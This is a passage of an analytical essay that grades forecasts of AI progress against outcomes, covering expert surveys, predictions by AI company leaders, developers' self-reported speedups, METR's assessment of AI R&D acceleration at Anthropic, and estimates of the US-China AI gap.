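Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, though, rising slowly at first, speeding up in the middle and levelling off near 100%. A standard S-curve through the same two points gives 77% for the end of 2025, which was much too high. Epoch AI's analyst had made a similar error. He expected a score well above 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. So people who extrapolated the trend could still be badly wrong, depending on which curve they chose.

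The experts also underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed in December 2025, their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%.

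This benchmark is noisy because each score came from only 15 problems, so each solution adds nearly seven percentage points. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five solutions were a smaller advance than they appeared. But luck can't explain the 53% score, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve eight of 15 problems less than once in a thousand attempts.

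The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the problems in September 2026.

Many panelists with low forecasts thought the earlier deadlines were almost impossible to meet because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Others thought AI lacked the necessary creativity, and one mathematician wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this kind of work at all. A low forecast based only on the prize rules isn't evidence that the panelist underestimated AI.

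In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was already close to the experts' forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

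The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. To grow from 1.5 to eight hours by the end of that year, it would have to double about every 23 months. Kokotajlo had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months before he shortened it to four months in April.

Panelists have raised their expectations somewhat. The institute asked them twice, about nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and raised their average about twice as much, as we would expect if they had been more surprised.

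### One panelist's record

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and has published the fullest account of how one panelist's forecasts turned out. Three of the five outcomes fell inside his intervals, and in the other two, AI progressed much faster than he expected.

One of those two was LiveCodeBench Pro, where he forecast 23% for the end of 2026. The other was FrontierMath, where Todd says he forecast 32% for the same date, which would make his error at least 62 points. But the panel's original question covered 2025, 2027 and 2030. If his 32% was for the end of 2025, he was only about nine points too low.

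Todd did better on the time horizon. He forecast six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought this was on track. He forecast $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading AI companies, and he thinks the actual figure may be lower, though still within his range.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected gains in benchmark scores by adding points when he should have multiplied. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar advance from 10% would take it to about 20%, not 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

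### Disagreement as evidence of overprecision

LEAP's results also allow a test for overprecision that doesn't depend on the outcomes. Across the questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variance in the combined forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty, and 51% came from disagreement between them. For any outcome:

average squared error = variance of the experts' central forecasts + (outcome − their average)²

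Suppose the total variance on a question is 100. Even if the outcome exactly matches the experts' average forecast, their average squared error will be 51 because their individual forecasts differ from that average, and any other outcome makes the error larger. But their stated uncertainty implies an average squared error of only 49. The experts could be calibrated as a group only if outcomes nearly always landed on their average forecast, so some of them are probably too certain.

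The difference between 49 and 51 is too small to matter by itself, since the institute estimated these shares by fitting curves to each person's three answers. A minority of experts with extreme forecasts could also account for much of the disagreement. So the test suggests that some of the experts are overprecise, but it doesn't show that most are.

### The disputed 23%

The survey behind the institute's first LEAP report asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

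These can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the percentage is then:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

She would give almost exactly the answer that the Forecasting Research Institute reported, even though she thinks rapid progress is less than half that likely. The institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the problem. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions. We can't tell from it whether the panel expects too little progress.

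A similar dispute followed a LEAP survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the official pool of superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. Anyone scoring this forecast should start from the full distribution of answers rather than either side's summary.

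### Which way the forecasts missed

The table counts the central forecasts of AI's abilities that were clearly too high or too low. For LEAP, it includes the forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and the Millennium Prize question for 2027.

| Record | AI did better than forecast | AI did worse than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| XPT | 4 | 0 |
| AI Digest, 2025 | 4 | 1 |
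| LEAP | 3 | 0 |

In total, 14 of the 16 errors were underestimates and two were overestimates. If the outcomes were independent and each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 14 underestimates would be only about 0.2%. But the outcomes aren't independent. MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath, for example, each appear twice. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, all 16 would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. Two of the 14 underestimates, RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey, were also too small to matter.

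In the AI Digest survey, individuals' one-year ranges for benchmark scores were about the right width, even though several group medians were wrong. LEAP's range for the end of 2025 was also right, but its ranges for 2027 and 2030 were too low. Economists' uncertainty estimates are similarly weak beyond a year. But Hypermind's 2022 ranges proved wrong in less than a year, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee good ranges.

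When the groups' ranges missed the actual result, AI had usually done better than forecasters expected. The ranges missed too often mainly because they were centred too low, so the groups' record looks more like Ben's than Ana's.

### Are benchmarks a fair test?

Tournament organisers choose benchmarks that AI hasn't mastered, because forecasting the others would be pointless. When the current score is 7%, a forecast of 13% can be at most 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. AI companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than useful abilities. Many benchmark surprises may share one cause, such as a better general training method.

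The choice of benchmarks doesn't fully excuse the forecasters, because they knew the starting scores. A forecaster who knows that AI often improves quickly on new benchmarks should allow for that. A commenter on Steinhardt's first report gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Revenue provides a better check, because it has no maximum and depends on what customers will pay. The AI Digest participants were unusually confident that AI would progress quickly, yet their median revenue forecast was about half the real figure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which described unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in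 September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Forecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark scores, but the two errors aren't independent evidence of bias, because better models attract more customers. Errors from different years are more helpful evidence. Minerva produced the surprise on MATH in 2022, three years before most of the LEAP and AI Digest results.

Forecasters haven't underestimated everything about AI. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points to Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical forecasts held up, including the one that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

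## What predictions by AI companies show

The best-known predictions by the heads of AI companies have mostly been too early, which makes them the main exception to the pattern in the surveys and tournaments. They are also harder to grade, because we have to work out from the wording what was supposed to happen, where and by when.

### Four predictions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it.

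In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. September was 18 months after Amodei spoke and a year after the later of the two dates he predicted. Claude may have passed 90% earlier, so at Anthropic the prediction was at most about a year late. In August, the company had said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

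But Amodei was answering a question about jobs and didn't limit his prediction to Anthropic, so he probably meant code in general. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding tools and its engineers can use new models before customers can, so it should reach 90% well before a typical bank or car manufacturer. Its figure therefore can't show that the prediction has come true for the industry.

Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. So AI could write 90% of the code without doing 90% of a programmer's job.

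Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer prediction in a January 2025 blog post. He wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

The first part came true for programmers. The 349 technical workers METR surveyed between February and April 2026 had been using coding agents for seven months on average, which puts the average start in about August 2025. The second part looks too early, even at Altman's own company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

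In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first of these goals.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment itself. The definition may also have become easier to meet. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could do tasks that take a person a few days. By September, OpenAI was describing a system that does well-defined tasks "under human direction". Its data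 show that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, which is acceptable for an intern but falls short of autonomy.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made the boldest of the four predictions. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in the following year, but he didn't name a test for this. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, so the claim is close to true in mathematics, but Musk was talking about intelligence in general.

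| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | At most about a year at Anthropic, probably longer for the industry |
| Altman: first agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents in 2025, but heavy use at OpenAI came in 2026 | None for the first agents, at least several months for the effect on output |
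| OpenAI: intern-level research assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI announced it on 6 September 2026 | None, by OpenAI's definition |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Not reached in general | At least 11 months |

None of these predictions was clearly too late. OpenAI's research goal did best. OpenAI could assign people and computers to it and decide what counted as success, whereas Amodei, Altman and Musk were predicting things that depended partly on what other companies would build or adopt.

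### Nearly right or mostly wrong?

In October 2026 Todd compared how different groups' forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were more or less the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it would have been sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

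Amodei's prediction just fits this rule if we use his later date, since he predicted a wait of six months and the actual wait was at most 18. If we use his earlier date, he predicted three months and the wait may have been 18, a proportionally much larger error. Musk allowed about 21 months, and 33 have already passed.

These errors are still small compared with the worst ones in the other direction. In December 2024, researchers forecast that AI would take 30 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, and it took about a seventeenth of that time. At Anthropic, AI took at most three to six times as long as forecast to reach the point of writing 90% of code.

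The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, though, because they were looking much further ahead. A prediction that something will happen in six months can be too late by at most six months, but too early by any amount. A prediction for 30 years from now can be too late by almost 30 years. If leaders mostly talk about the next year or two, nearly all their large errors will be predictions that were too early, whatever their underlying bias.

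AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher verdict than Todd's. By 4 September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks and marked four of those five as missed, including those by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The only hit came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who predicted in a bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

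Todd and the Ledger largely agree about what happened, but they grade the predictions by different criteria. The Ledger checks whether an event had happened by the deadline, which matters to anyone whose plans depended on the date. Todd measures how far off the date was, which matters more if you want to adjust the next prediction. A company that hired no programmers in 2025 because of Amodei's remark would have made a mistake, but a smaller one than a company that ignored the remark and assumed that AI would not write most code for another decade.

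A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't show when a prediction was too slow. Suppose one person says AI will solve a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2025, another says by the end of 2054, and AI solves it in September 2026. The first person fails for missing by nine months, while the second misses by 28 years but passes because AI met the deadline. With enough predictions of this kind, the most cautious forecasters would always get the best grades.

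Measuring delay has the opposite weakness, because we can't measure it until the event happens. For Musk's prediction, we know only that the delay is at least 11 months, and it could end up being one year or ten.

Both kinds of grade also depend on choosing the right event. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger marks this as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States kept growing, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This growth shows that his advice was bad, but we can't tell from it whether the software could read scans better than radiologists in 2021, since hospitals might have kept hiring either way.

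### Which predictions people remember

All three settled predictions by company leaders missed. That is a bad record, but we can't treat them as typical, because the Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and predictions usually attract attention by being extreme.

Suppose ten executives forecast the same milestone, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of one year. If newspapers quote only the earliest date, the quoted forecast will on average be about a year and a half too early. Readers will conclude that executives exaggerate, even though the ten forecasts as a group were unbiased.

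The same selection happens within one person's statements. A few weeks after his post, Musk said in an interview that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come "next year, within two years". He also missed the later deadline, April 2026, but someone compiling a list of failures would naturally choose the earlier one. People usually quote Amodei's 90% figure and leave out his comment that programmers would still have to do the rest of the job.

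Bold predictions that come true are less likely to appear on such lists. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called it "pure fantasy".

A fairer sample would include every dated prediction from a set of speeches and interviews chosen before anyone checks the results. Amodei's conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations contains at least three: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, AI possibly writing essentially all of it in twelve months, and models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years. The second was also too early, since even Anthropic was reporting only "over 90%" six months after the deadline. The third falls due between 2027 and 2029.

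Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he wasn't sure he would have predicted how it would develop in coding. He was recalling his expectations, so they may seem more accurate than a written record would show. An error of a year or two is small for a ten-year forecast but very large for one of three to six months.

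### How sure were they?

The dates AI company leaders predicted were mostly too early, so they overestimated the pace of progress. Their predictions don't show whether they were also overprecise, because the leaders gave no probabilities.

An executive who says "by next year" might be 55% sure or 99% sure. The Ledger marks three predictions by leaders as missed, and none of the speakers stated a probability. If the predictions were independent and each speaker had correctly put the chance of being right at 40%, all three would miss about 22% of the time. If each had correctly put it at 90%, all three would miss once in a thousand times. Without the speakers' probabilities, we can't tell whether the three misses are unremarkable or strong evidence of overconfidence.

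The wording of these predictions gives little indication of how certain the speakers were. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce and called the research intern "plausible", either of which could mean 30% or 70%. Amodei said "I think" about AI writing 90% of code but "may" about it writing essentially all code, so he was presumably less sure of the second. Musk's "probably" at least implies more than 50%. Newspapers remove even these hints when they shorten the predictions to "Altman predicts" or "Musk says AI will".

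Leaders of AI companies sometimes give probabilities for their predictions. When Amodei predicted Nobel-level models within two to four years, he put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". With enough predictions stated this way, we could check his calibration.

### Developers who thought they were faster

All of these are predictions about the future, but psychologists originally used "overestimation" to mean overrating one's own performance. The clearest evidence of that in AI comes from programmers.

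In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task and compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. METR found that they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Even after doing the work, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which differed from METR's measurement by about 40 percentage points.

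METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning, who had no stake in the work, to predict the result. They expected AI to save 39% and 38% of the time, respectively, a larger error than the developers made. In Buehler and colleagues' experiment on student assignments, by contrast, observers were more pessimistic than the people doing the work. So at least part of the developers' mistake probably came from a general belief about how useful AI was, rather than from vanity.

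The trial covered only 16 developers, who used the AI tools of early 2025 on code they already knew well. METR ran a second trial in late 2025, and the data from it suggested that AI had started to speed developers up. But by then many developers didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI. If they left the tasks AI helped with most out of the trial, it would have understated the benefit.

In its 2026 survey, METR distinguished *speed*, how much faster people finish tasks, from *value*, how much more useful their work is. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but very little value if the dashboard isn't important to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On METR's three measures of value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

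Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who said on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see published work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have corrected too far. The respondents were also self-selected, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

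Surveys of AI companies' own employees have the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own previous findings that it is hard to get calibrated answers to questions like these.

Anthropic later appeared to endorse an estimate that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

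By October 2026 the figures were higher still. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic polled its staff informally, and they said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

These two numbers don't necessarily conflict. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and half to waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. With AI, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The staff may well have overestimated their speed, but we can't tell by how much from the difference between 12 and two.

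### When Anthropic understated its progress

The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI was helping them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an error in the opposite direction.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

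METR then spent 11 weeks on its own assessment, which ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR measured progress with a score that combines many benchmarks, and found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

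That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

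Readers can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's statement in August may still have been literally true. It was about how much AI sped up the research, whereas METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic's progress with its own past and includes every cause. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR objected mainly that "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers the impression of a smaller speedup.

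The difference between just under two and just over two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

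People outside the company had also expected less. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These appear to have been sincere underestimates.

Anthropic's case is different because we know something about what it believed as well as what it published. In its private report, Anthropic treated a factor above two as plausible, but its public report gave readers the impression that the factor hadn't exceeded two. So the public figure isn't good evidence that Anthropic's researchers underestimated their own progress, and they may have judged it quite accurately.

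The same caution applies to predictions that were too early, because a public statement that errs in the company's favor is weak evidence of overconfidence. A company that is raising money or selling AI has a reason to name an early date, whatever its leaders think, and one whose safety policy imposes new duties at a threshold has a reason to report a figure below it. Neither reason proves that anyone was insincere. Leaders who have spent years building AI may honestly expect it to arrive soon.

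Forecasts that companies make for their own use would be better evidence. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received from Anthropic, which included forecasts of a future model's scores. Staff presumably make such forecasts to plan their work, so they have little reason to exaggerate. If AI companies recorded these forecasts with ranges and published them after releasing the models, outsiders could check them for bias and overprecision.

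## Whether labs and countries overrate their position against rivals

A lab that says it is ahead of its rivals may be right. To show that it overrates itself, we need a dated claim about its rank or lead from someone inside the lab, and an independent measurement of the same gap at about the same time.

Few claims about AI can be paired with a measurement like this. The evidence on how people judge their own papers, businesses and countries is firmer, but much of it is also incomplete because researchers often ask people about themselves and forget to ask about their rivals.

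### AI researchers and their own papers

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had just submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021. They asked respondents how likely the conference was to accept each paper, and told them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The average answer was 67.7%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions.

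The authors who answered the survey didn't have much better papers than everyone else, since only 27% of their answers were about accepted papers. Some may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers, although they had been promised that nobody would see them during the review.

On average, the authors overestimated their chances by about 41 points. We can't calculate their overplacement because the survey didn't ask what chance they would have given someone else's paper. If they gave other papers the 21% they had just read about, they thought they had a lead of 47 points when their real lead was about one. If they ignored that figure and gave other papers a 60% chance, they thought they led by only eight points, and most of their error came from believing that NeurIPS is easy to get into.

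The second explanation is hard to believe, because NeurIPS accepts a similar share of papers every year. Authors who expect acceptance are therefore predicting that reviewers will put their paper in roughly the top quarter. About half of the answers put the chance of acceptance at 75% or more. In the inequality that Benoît and colleagues proved, this makes q × x equal to 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38, but it couldn't exceed 0.26 if authors were rational and knew the acceptance rate. Much of the error is therefore probably overplacement.

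The authors were also too certain. Their estimates matched the actual acceptance rate fairly well up to 35%, but above that, papers given higher estimates were no more likely to be accepted. Reviewing is also unpredictable. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed about 23% of them, so an author could be right that her paper was one of the best and still be wrong to give it a 95% chance of acceptance.

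Experience helped only a little. Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by its squared error, so zero is perfect. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee its reviewers scored 0.33. Predicting the 21% from the question for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

In Moore and Healy's quizzes, people placed themselves too low relative to others on hard tasks. NeurIPS is a hard contest, but NeurIPS authors placed themselves too high. Self-selection may explain the difference. They chose to submit papers they thought were good, and may not have allowed for everyone else having done the same.

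### Businesses and countries

Camerer and Lovallo's market-entry experiment isolates this mistake better than the conference survey does. Entrants were ranked by chance in some rounds and by skill in others, and more people entered when skill decided the ranking. Innovation Growth Lab reports that the entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 when ranks were random, compared with a loss of $1.56 when ranks depended on skill. A general tendency to take risks can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both kinds of round.

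Psychologists and economists still disagree about what to call this. *Overconfidence, Competition Neglect, and Competition Entry* classifies the research that followed Camerer and Lovallo as work on how people overestimate their own ability. But an entrant's losses don't show whether she overestimated her own knowledge of sports or underestimated her opponents' knowledge.

Whether people enter an industry too readily also depends on how easy it looks. *Overconfidence* describes a later experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard.

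Asking people about both themselves and their competitors avoids some of these problems. In 1988 Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported on 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81% of whom gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success. Only 39% gave a chance that high to any business like theirs.

*We Made History* (Zaromb, Roediger and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of whether people overrate their country. In it, 6,185 students in 35 countries estimated, from 0 to 100%, what share of world history their own country had contributed, but didn't rate other countries. The average was 11% in Switzerland, 30% in the United States and 61% in Russia. The averages for all the countries added up to 1,156%, although the true shares can't total more than 100%.

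These students certainly overestimated, but we can't tell whether they overplaced their countries. The average national estimate was 33%. If a student would also have given 33% to each of the other 34 countries, she is bad at estimating shares but doesn't think her own country is special. *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* raises this problem with the study, which took the total as evidence of "national narcissism". A second question, about a neighbouring country, would have helped a lot in showing whether students overplaced their own.

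Roediger and Jäggi, in *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World*, connect the result to research on groups whose members each claim credit for shared work. The larger the group, the more the total of its members' claims exceeds 100%. This could apply to a large AI lab, where hundreds of people worked on the same model, but it concerns credit within the lab, not the lab's rank against others.

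### Measuring the gap between the US and China

The most common claim about rivals' positions in AI, and the easiest to check, is how far the US leads China. Epoch AI measures this lead with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of this index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

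Most measurements from 2026 compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. Barry makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

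| What is behind | Compared with | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | US models | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open model, since January 2026 | Best closed model | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, 3 December 2026 | Best closed model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best US open model, 3 December 2026 | Best closed model | 177 days | Raschka |
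| Best open model in cybersecurity | Best closed model | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open models on public benchmarks | Closed models | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models on private benchmarks | Closed models | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap between open and closed models isn't the same as the gap between China and the US, so the first two rows don't show that China caught up by three months in 2026. Amazon Ergo, an open American model, is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed.

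On 3 December, China was at most 93 days behind the US on this index, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, is Chinese and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, is American. The gap was smaller if a closed Chinese model was better than Kimi. This estimate covers only public models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private ones.

The gap also changes from day to day. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93, because no better open model had appeared. Customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's service since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. Estimates of "under two months" in October and "three months" in December could therefore both have been right.

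People also disagree because some measure the gap in points and others in time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models has largely closed. This is consistent with a lag of several months. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores only 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, but at the current rate of improvement, 8% is three months of progress.

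Even a single index leaves a lot of uncertainty about the size of a lead. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model from September 2025, a score of 145.3, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2. The best models took about 11 months to improve by the width of that range in 2024 and 2025. A claim about the lead therefore has to be wrong by quite a few months before we can call it overplacement with any confidence.

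### What Americans have claimed

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt said that the US was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On Epoch AI's index, the gap hasn't exceeded 14 months since 2023, so Schmidt seems to have overrated his country's lead by at least 10 months. He may have been thinking of chips as well as models, which would make his figure more defensible. By December 2024 he said that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

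The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the following month, and many Americans were shocked by how good it was. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the best closed models at its release. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. That was about right, or slightly understated the American lead compared with Epoch AI's average of seven months.

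AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, also written after R1, forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028. It based this mainly on computing power, estimating that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expecting these shares to stay roughly the same through 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. An American who says that the US has a large lead in chips therefore isn't overplacing the country.

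The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, gave a wider estimate, putting China between three and 12 months behind, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). This range contains nearly every measurement in the table, so it's a sensible summary of the uncertainty, but it's so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the US and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. That figure is the claim most likely to look like overplacement, but it is a goal. About the present, the paper says only that US systems are "at least several months ahead", and that such estimates are uncertain.

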